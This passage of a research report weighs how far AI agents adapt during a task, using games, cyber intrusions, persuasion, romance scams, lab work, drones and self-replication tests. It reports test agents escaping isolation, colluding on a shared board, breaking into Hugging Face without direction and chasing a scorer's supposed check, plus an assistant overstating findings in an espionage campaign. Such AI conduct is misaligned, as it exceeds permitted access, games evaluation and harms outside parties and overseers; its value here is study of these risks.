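This weakness is easy to repair. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and use it to make the choice. In rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots designed to exploit patterns, the model's average score stayed close to zero, which is break-even, even though the bots could see the whole match history and the model could not. An agent with access to a terminal could run a random number generator instead.

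### Evidence from longer games

Random choice is enough in rock-paper-scissors because the equilibrium is simple, but in poker a model has to know roughly how often to bluff in a vast number of situations. In Asawa and colleagues' poker test, keeping notes hurt more than it helped. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from two very small poker games, where an agent learned to exploit flawed players while remaining robust against equilibrium play.

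*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaggle's poker tournament, which has a good design for studying adaptation on a larger scale. Models play 100 hands in a row with the full history in their context, and both players' cards become visible after each hand. The prompt tells them to start from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. They then replay the same deals with the seats swapped, which reduces the effect of luck. Total winnings can't separate adaptation from general skill, but a comparison of early and late hands could. The latest models have also played in *GENSTRAT* (2026), a tournament of 50 games that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But each model could see its opponent's moves only from the current deal, so the tournament doesn't test learning over a long match.

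Language models with fixed weights can adjust to an opponent within a match, and some do it better than people when the opponent follows a simple pattern. The evidence that they can adjust is much weaker when the opponent is also modeling them.

### How many meetings a fixed policy can survive

The danger to a fixed policy grows with the number of times an opponent can test it. Suppose a policy has a weakness that the opponent has a 1% chance of discovering in each meeting, and that the opponent wins every later meeting. Over *N* meetings, the average share that take place before the opponent knows the weakness is

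(1 − 0.99ᴺ) / (0.01 · *N*)

| Meetings | Share before the opponent knows the weakness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

Now suppose the developer retrains the policy after every 100 meetings, and each update removes the known weakness but leaves another that is just as easy to find. The share then stays at 63% no matter how long the contest lasts. Updating after every ten meetings would raise it to 96%. KataGo's history roughly fits this pattern, except that its later weaknesses were sometimes harder to exploit.

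A fixed policy is safest when it meets an opponent only a few times or when its play is close to equilibrium. In a small game, a developer can check how close the policy is to equilibrium by calculating how much a worst-case opponent could gain. Nobody can do that calculation for a game as large as Go, and a long record of wins is only weak evidence that a policy is close to equilibrium. A policy is most exposed when there are many possible strategies, the opponent can keep probing with little effort or risk, and any weakness the opponent finds can still be exploited in later meetings.

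In a dangerous activity, the agent may be the one with the fixed policy, and its targets would have to find the weakness. A company that faces a single attack has little time to do so. But copies of an agent share weights, so if fifty companies face the same agent and compare their records, each can learn from all fifty encounters. If the model is publicly available, they could also practice against it in advance, as the researchers did with KataGo. The attacker can respond by making the copies less alike, and the defenders would then have to repeat much of their search.

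## Cyberattacks on networks whose defenders respond

A company can't respond to an agent inside its network until it notices the agent. In recent intrusions, detection typically took about two weeks, while criminals needed less than an hour to spread from the first machine to a second. How much an attack relies on learning during the task therefore depends partly on how soon defenders respond.

### How fast attackers move and defenders react

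Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first entry into a network and their move to another machine. For criminal groups, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

Detection is far slower. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network in 2025, up from 11, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Its investigators saw criminals aim for immediate damage while spies tried to stay as long as possible. Espionage intrusions can last four months, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026).

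Some criminals break into a network and then hand their access to a second group. The median time from entry to handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Nobody can study a network in 22 seconds. The groups had probably arranged or automated the handoff beforehand, so the figure has little to do with learning.

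Defenders are slowest at repairing flaws. Organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to SecurityWeek's report on Verizon's annual study of data breaches.

The table compares these intervals with the times given earlier for the two kinds of learning. An agent takes nine seconds to write a turn of 1,000 tokens, and the fastest retraining on live data takes five hours.

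| Interval | 2025 | Earlier | Nine-second turns that fit | Five-hour updates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to handoff (median) | 22 seconds | Over 8 hours (2022) | 2 | 0 |
| Entry to spread (average) | 29 minutes | About 48 minutes (2024) | 193 | 0 |
| Entry to detection (median) | 14 days | 11 days (2024) | 134,400 | 67 |
| Full patching (median) | 43 days | 32 days (2024) | 412,800 | 206 |

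The numbers of turns are upper limits, since commands also take time to run. Even so, an agent could read and react to many results in the half hour before the average criminal reaches a second machine. That half hour is too short for any retraining, but two weeks would allow dozens of the fastest updates. Getting a lesson into a new frontier model takes an estimated 132 to 230 days, which is longer than every interval in the table and the four months of the longest espionage cases.

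CrowdStrike and Mandiant count different intrusions, and both sell security services, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But 14 days is nearly 700 times as long as 29 minutes, and differences in counting are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a typical intrusion, probably no person is working against the intruder during the initial spread through the network. Automatic defenses may block an account or a connection immediately, but many follow rules that stay the same until somebody changes them.

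### Flaws that many companies share

Attackers most often get in through software flaws, which accounted for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, according to Positive Technologies. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that flaws overtook stolen passwords in Verizon's data this year for the first time in nearly two decades.

A widely known software flaw meets all four conditions under which a slow update is soon enough. The same program runs at thousands of companies, the flaw often stays unrepaired for weeks, an attack that works at one company will often work at the next, and anyone can install a copy of the program to practice on. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. SecurityWeek reports that organizations fully repaired only 26% of these last year, down from 38%, while the number that a typical organization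 had to deal with grew by half. A model that learned about such a flaw four or five months late would still find many networks vulnerable to it.

The attacker may not need to wait for that model, because an agent can read public warnings about a flaw during the task. Retraining can add the general skill of using such warnings, which carries over from one flaw to the next. Premise 2 is often false for this part of the work, since success requires little that is new.

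Retraining is less useful for flaws that nobody has announced. Positive Technologies reports that the first attack comes, on average, seven days before the patch. Attackers exploit some flaws only after publication, but for those exploited earlier, there is no public warning to read or train on, and somebody has to find the flaw. A later model may be better at finding flaws in general, which would be the kind of improvement that the next-model reading of premise 4 rules out.

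The rise in such attacks is weak evidence that AI already adapts quickly. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) emphasizes the role of AI and says attackers can now compromise systems within hours instead of months. But according to CPO Magazine, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to companies falling behind on patching than to AI, although they expect new AI models to make the problem worse. Both could be right, because AI may speed up individual attacks even if slow patching explains more of the rise.

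### Finding a way through an unfamiliar network

An agent that breaks into a company's network still has to find its target, and its training probably didn't include that network's layout. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models handle this on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

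In May, a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of progress. It represents an industrial control system, and the new version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no model had completed it before.

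Cooling Tower resembles the unfamiliar control system in earlier sections. The result suggests that fixed weights can be enough for such a system, but it doesn't show how much of the simulation was new to the model.

Small gains in reliability make a large difference over a 32-step attack. If every step were equally hard, a model that completed the attack 30% of the time would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time. To complete it 60% of the time, the model would need to succeed at each step 98.4% of the time, which means cutting its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%. An agent that recovers from a few more of its errors can therefore complete many more attacks.

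Neither of AISI's simulated networks had active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Even modest defenses could greatly reduce the agent's success rate. If defenders had a 2% chance of catching and stopping the agent at each of the 32 steps, it would get through undetected 52% of the time, and a success rate of 60% would fall to 31%. With a 5% chance at each step, the success rate would fall to 12%. These detection rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agent doesn't learn from the defenders' reactions or become more careful. AISI has announced harder tests with active defenses, which could show how well an agent does either, but it doesn't appear to have published any results from them.

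### A campaign that people steered

Human attackers can also do some of the learning themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to go from scouting a target to attacking it. Claude sometimes overstated its findings and reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

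The campaign relied largely on widely available tools, so it's weak evidence about how an agent handles something new. It does show that a few human decisions can keep a mostly automated attack going despite errors the agent doesn't catch. But nobody ran the same campaign without the human operators, so their contribution is unknown.

Anthropic, the model's developer, ended the campaign by closing the group's accounts during an investigation that lasted about ten days. An agent's ability to learn within a task doesn't help an operator who has lost access to the model. A developer can't cut off access in this way to an open-weight model that attackers run themselves.

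### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, is an unusually well-documented case of agents breaking into a real network without human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents that were supposed to be isolated found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how an automated scorer would judge their work.

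Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

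| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet |
| July 11, 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private files |
| July 11, 06:00 | The number of agents taking part climbs rapidly |
| July 11, 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on a production machine |
| July 12, 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same time |
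| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

According to OpenAI, the agents went from their first commands on one machine to administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked computers) in less than 13 hours. Getting from the exposed credentials to that access took less than two days in total. Because this was a test rather than a training run, the agents had to rely on their context and on one another. Premise 3 is therefore false for at least one large, unfamiliar network in real use.

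Discoveries also spread quickly. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one confirmed that it could read private files. The share began to climb rapidly within an hour and a half and later passed 90%. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a summary of the company's timeline posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. This resembles the exploration that meta-learning rewards in much simpler settings.

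The agents' greatest failure was also a failure of learning. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out the answers their tasks required. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they had. Instead, the false belief spread through their shared notes as efficiently as their discoveries had, and the group spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist.

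At other times the agents did change course. One that coordinated much of the work assigned others to check whether Hugging Face's computers also ran the targets of its own test. After they found no connection, it seems to have stopped pursuing the attack.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. They warn that these copies made errors and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also can't say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from the published account. Both investigations describe the same sequence of events, so the times of the main events are better supported than the explanations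 of why the agents acted as they did.

### How the agents dealt with a response

We can learn little from the attack about contests with live defenders, because the agents met so few. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, about two and a half days after the first private files leaked. This was much faster than Mandiant's median of 14 days, but the agents had gained administrator access long before.

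By then most of the agents had already stopped for some other reason. The eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended many runs at once, but they don't know the cause.

They quote three of the agents that were still running when their access failed. One found that a login token had expired, considered whether it could make a new one and decided to wait. Another saw an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A third recognized that its credential was no longer valid and told the others. The second agent noticed the change but apparently misdiagnosed it, mistaking a defender's action for a technical fault. Some agents in Singh and colleagues' altered terminals failed at the same stage. Three quotations can't show how most of the agents would have behaved,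 let alone what they would have done if the coordinators had still been running.

Fixed obstacles sometimes contained an agent without any human response. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol ran commands on a production machine, but the machine's limited permissions blocked its attempts to see most of the wider cluster. Other agents got further by different routes.

OpenAI had also responded to an earlier intrusion, in which agents in a previous test took over a server that supplied software packages inside the company. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5. Over two days, it blocked the paths the agents had used and switched to a new server, which erased their messages. Tests resumed on July 7, and the first agents in Wijk and colleagues' data started at about 21:00. By 17:00 the next day, agents were exchanging messages again by another method, so the repair had prevented messaging for about 20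 hours.

Tens of thousands of the new agents started work, and enough of them looked for a way to communicate that some found one. They didn't have the old messages and may not have known about the repair, so they may not have been adapting rapidly to a defender, even though it looks that way. An attacker can sometimes get past a changed defense by making many new attempts, even if no single agent understands what changed.

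Slow learning may have helped too. OpenAI says it trained the internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that the model was in training while an earlier message board existed. An agent wrote the first request to other agents on May 12, 57 days before the July tests led to a new board. If training taught the model to look for other agents, a lesson from one set of tasks made later copies adapt faster in another. That would be further evidence against the next-model reading of premise 4. But nobody has shown that this happened, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover how the behavior arose in training.

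### Defenders who learn at both speeds

Defenders can use the same fast learning as attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped detect the attack by separating important signals from routine noise in the company's security data. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days.

Hugging Face couldn't use the first models it tried. Their developers' safeguards blocked its requests because the records of a real attack looked like an attempt to carry one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. A defender who prepares such a model in advance can avoid this delay.

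Better tools don't help if the people using them misjudge what they find. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27, a day after agents first took over the package server. Staff traced the activity to a test in which agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover the next day that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories. As with agents in an altered terminal, much of the delay came after the first evidence appeared, in working out what it meant and deciding what to do.

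Defenders also adapt more slowly through software patches, a process that resembles retraining a fleet of AI models. OpenAI reported the flaws in the package server to JFrog, the company that makes the software. A patch for such a flaw can protect every customer who installs it, including those whose networks the agents never attacked. But networks remain vulnerable until their owners install the patch, and Verizon's reported median of 43 days for a full repair leaves attackers plenty of time.

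A developer can act on all copies of its own model much faster, and the hundreds of agents were vulnerable to this because they shared weights. OpenAI reported that by July 23, three days after making the connection, it had shut down all work with the internal model's family except one little-used version, which it found and stopped on July 29.

Defenders can also make an attacker's notes outdated by changing stolen passwords. Few companies could change all their passwords every few minutes in normal operation, but they could change those of the affected accounts that often once they knew an intruder was in the network.

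The July attack spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. If such an alert had gone out when the agents first ran commands on a production machine, responders would have had up to 13 hours before the agents gained administrator access across several clusters. Against a criminal group with an average breakout time, they would have less than half an hour before the intruder reached a second machine.

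## Persuasion, laboratory work, drone warfare and self-replication

A person in a conversation reacts much sooner than the staff of a company under attack, because almost every message gets a reply. In a laboratory, a mistake may take days to show, and in a drone war the enemy usually takes weeks to respond to a new weapon. How much an AI agent has to learn during such a task depends on these delays and on whether people do some of the learning for it.

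### Persuading one listener

A persuader has to decide what to say next when a listener raises an objection, loses interest or changes her mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI persuaders with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

In three of the four experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners which kind of partner they had. The table shows how much more their agreement rose than that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

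| Persuader | Extra rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

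Most of the AI's lead came from its faster, longer replies. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across all the groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

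These results weaken premise 2 for persuasion. A model that wins by supplying more facts is mostly using knowledge from its training and may not need to learn much about the listener. People who said they had relied on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who had relied on facts.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but only tied with them, so the debaters may have chosen their facts better or responded more closely to what the listener said. The AI may also have picked facts to suit the listener's last reply, which a count of claims doesn't capture. Comparing a conversation with a fixed text that contains the same facts could measure the value of such adjustments,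 but these experiments didn't do that.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. They concluded that both matter more than personalization or a larger model. Personalization usually means fitting a message to facts known in advance about a person, such as her age or politics, so a small benefit from it doesn't rule out a larger benefit from responding to her objections during the conversation.

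### Improving a message across thousands of listeners

The 51% gain came from changing the weights between conversations. Persuasion suits this kind of slow update because it meets all four conditions for retraining to replace within-task learning: many people hold similar opinions, those opinions usually change slowly, an argument that moves one listener will often move another, and a survey can supply the result within minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs several of the researchers, doesn't let them share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because someone with bad intentions could combine them with the measured changes of opinion to train a persuasive model.

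An operator can also apply lessons from earlier listeners without changing the model's weights. In the 2026 experiments, researchers instructed each model to focus on providing information because earlier research had found that this strategy worked best. The models therefore did not have to learn the strategy during each conversation.

One conversation reveals very little of this kind. Suppose 2% of strangers reply to one opening message and 3% reply to another. An operator would have to send each message to about 3,800 people for an ordinary statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent talking to one person can't discover which opening is better, but an operator who sends 10,000 messages a day could find out within a day and give the answer to every copy of the agent.

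In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed to raise money against 18 canvassers from a firm that had collected donations for Save the Children for seven years. The researchers instructed the model to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in a previous study. Each listener then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

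Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the listeners again, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading matters less to a fraudster, who needs only one payment, than to a political campaign that needs votes next year and may therefore have to talk to people repeatedly.

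The listeners were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger for 15 minutes. A person who receives an unexpected message can ignore it, and the experiments don't show how well an AI would persuade her to start reading.

### Scams that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends someone by text for weeks or months, then steers the victim toward a fake investment. The victim's mood, circumstances and suspicions change over that time, so the fraudster has to remember a great deal. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of whom traffickers had forced into the work, and then ran a week-long experiment on the trust-building stage.

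Each of the 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners for seven days, believing that both were human. One partner was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries. Every morning, the harness gave the agent its invented life story, a plan for the day, a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages. This text was the agent's only source of information about the participant.

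On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with ten participants (46%) and the human partners with four (18%). Participants also reported trusting the AI more, and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The experiment is some evidence against premise 3, because an agent with fixed weights kept up a relationship for a week. But it was small, and 10 of the 32 participants dropped out. The human partners had only six hours of training, and they and the AI recommended different apps. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, so much of the strategy was ready before the first message. The AI may have won trust mainly by being attentive and always available, which requires a good memory but little ability to work out anything new.

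Real scam operations divide the work in a way that also limits how much lower-level staff have to adapt. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found victims and built trust. They dropped anyone who replied rarely or remained doubtful, so they spent little time on the people hardest to persuade. Some managers also hand out collections of AI prompts that have worked before, which spreads lessons to the whole staff without any retraining.

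Senior specialists take over when it is time to get the money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage requires improvisation, close attention to the victim's emotions and quick answers to resistance, and that it is too important to leave to a machine. Premise 2 is most plausible at this stage, but for now people do the learning. A mistake here wastes weeks of work, and a careful manager might avoid even a small risk, so the insiders' caution doesn't prove that an AI would fail.

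### At the laboratory bench

Biological experiments fail for reasons that are hard to see. Cells may die because of contamination, a wrong ingredient or clumsy handling, and the problem can take days to notice. When a person does the lab work with advice from an AI model, the person does most of the adapting. The model can diagnose problems only from what the person notices and describes or photographs, and any new plan depends on the person's skill in carrying it out.

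Good answers to written questions don't guarantee good results in a laboratory. According to a researcher's post for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models would help 153 people with little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

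The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They had to find their own methods and choose their own materials, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

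Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the data are compatible with the models multiplying the completion rate by 2.6 or cutting it by three-quarters.

People with AI models had more of an advantage on smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, they were more likely to reach the stage than people without AI models. When growing cells, 68.8% of the people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video, unlike text, can show how to hold an instrument.

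The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examine the participants' conversations with the models and argue that the models' frequent errors held novices back, as well as their lack of hands-on skill. They found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

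If they are right, retraining removed part of the problem. The new models came too late for the people in the trial, but someone who starts the same work now would get better help. The trial lasted eight weeks, and new frontier models have recently appeared 60 to 75 days apart, so a person who works for several months might be able to switch to a better model partway through and keep what she has learned from hands-on work.

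Better advice might still not lead to more completed experiments. Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. On tasks done at a computer, the benefit is already clear. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best answers out of them or when to trust them. According to Hindustan Times, novices with AI scored 28% on a virology troubleshooting test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone.

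Evidence is mixed on how much people gain from using the models more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in the institute's internal studies, novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells.

Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) calls relying on it a weak security strategy because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but fewer than 7% completed the core sequence.

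### Experiments that robots carry out

In a robotic laboratory, the model does some of the adapting that a person would otherwise do. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way to make a harmless protein. The robots ran more than 36,000 experiments in six rounds over six months, and the cost fell to $422 per gram, compared with a previous record of $698.

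Each round averaged 6,000 experiments, so the model needed only a few chances to revise its plan. The mathematics of batched learning suggests that a few revisions can be enough when conditions stay the same and no single mistake is fatal, and both were roughly true here.

People still did part of the learning. They chose the goal and set limits on the experiments. The biggest improvement came when they gave GPT-5 access to the internet and data analysis tools. They improved two of the main ingredients at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the gain was due to the model.

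People also handled most unexpected physical problems in a newer system. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan DNA experiments and coordinate the machines that carry them out. Humans prepared the chemicals, replaced supplies and helped when equipment failed. An agent may be able to choose the next experiment without updating its weights but still need a person to free a jammed machine.

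### Weeks between measure and countermeasure

Much of the change in drone warfare is in the enemy's equipment. Brull (2026), who runs the company FibreCoat, describes how each innovation in Ukraine has prompted another on the opposing side. For example, Ukrainian reconnaissance drones led Russia to develop better jamming and short-range air defenses.

Estimates of how long a cycle takes range from weeks to months. In an article from the think tank CEPA, the drone expert Samuel Bendett put it at two weeks to three months, and the war correspondent David Kirichenko said a few months was typical, though some cycles took only a few weeks. Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that development that would normally take years now takes weeks or even days. These are informed judgments rather than measurements, and they may cover different things, since changing a radio setting takes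 less time than designing a new aircraft. The Australian Army Research Centre reports, based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, that uncrewed systems have made the cycle faster.

An organization can take longer to adopt an invention than its engineers take to build it. In Al Jazeera's *Ukraine to help down Iran’s drones*, the Ukrainian drone pioneer Andrey Pronin says that Russia takes weeks to copy a Ukrainian invention. His example is drones that trail an optical fiber in place of a radio link. Ukrainian engineers first built them in early 2023, but their commanders initially rejected the idea, and Russia then copied it and produced the drones in large numbers.

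The table applies the earlier formula, 1 − *L*/*P*, to a drone's AI software. The result is the share of time the software would be up to date if each countermeasure made the old version useless.

| Delay before the update (*L*) | Two-week cycle | Three-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 99% | Over 99% |
| 7 days | 50% | 92% |
| 60 days | 0% | 33% |

An army that can retrain and distribute a small model within a week could keep up with most of these changes, but one that waits for a developer's next frontier model would usually be too late. Whether Premise 4 is true in this field therefore depends on who controls the updates and how often they make them.

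Some countermeasures require new hardware, which changing a model's weights cannot provide. Just Security describes how Ukraine responded to attack drones costing up to $50,000 each by building a system of cheap defenses, including drones that intercept other drones. By early 2026, Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day. This adaptation came from engineers, factories and the soldiers who told them what had failed.

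### A change met in flight

A drone that flies into a jammer can't wait a week for new software. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control radios that detect jamming as it happens and switch channels automatically. The radio follows a fixed rule, much like the lever player's. Its designers knew that drones would encounter jamming and decided in advance how the radio should respond.

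A built-in response of this kind works only for changes that somebody expected, and an enemy can study it. According to GIS Reports, the radios change frequency predictably, so an opponent could in theory imitate the control signal, although Russian forces have been better at jamming it. If they learned to imitate it, the same method might work against every drone with that radio until the next update. KataGo was vulnerable in the same way while its weights stayed fixed.

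A drone controlled through optical fiber has no radio link to jam, so it can fly past a jammer without adapting. Engineers have removed the drone's need to respond to jamming, which makes premise 2 false for this threat.

These accounts provide little evidence about premise 3, because they describe simple rules in a radio and learning by people between flights. A better test would be an autonomous drone that meets a new kind of decoy and has minutes to detect, using a small onboard computer, that its usual way of recognizing targets no longer works. It would get few chances to experiment, and one bad guess might destroy it. In such cases, learning between missions is more useful than learning during one, provided that a video link or another drone records what went wrong. The next crew can then avoid the same mistake, as the travelers on the ten-junction path could learn from the fatal turns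 of those before them.

### Copying itself to other computers

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up a running copy with the same abilities on a computer it can reach. To do this outside its developer's control, the system would have to obtain its own weights, find computing power, install the copy and keep it running. Conditions could change at every stage. A cloud company might demand proof of identity, a bank might close an account, or an administrator might find the copy and delete it.

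The UK AI Security Institute tests some of the skills needed for self-replication with a benchmark called RepliBench. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy on new machines and keeping access to them.

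AISI said in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it. AISI also had no evidence at that time of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

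The tests run in a closed environment, often with simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies. A simulated company has no staff who might become suspicious of a customer and change the rules. AISI therefore treats failure as more informative than success. A model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate itself, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them.

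*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, reports success in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task (65%). This isn't comparable to AISI's similar figure, because *SOCK* also counts copying a file on the same machine, which is far easier than copying it to another one.

Both sets of results are more than a year old. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to clusters at Hugging Face without human direction, so agents can now do at least part of the work of obtaining computers outside a simulation. The attack doesn't show that they could have installed working copies of themselves there or kept those copies running once people began looking for them.

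### When no developer sends updates

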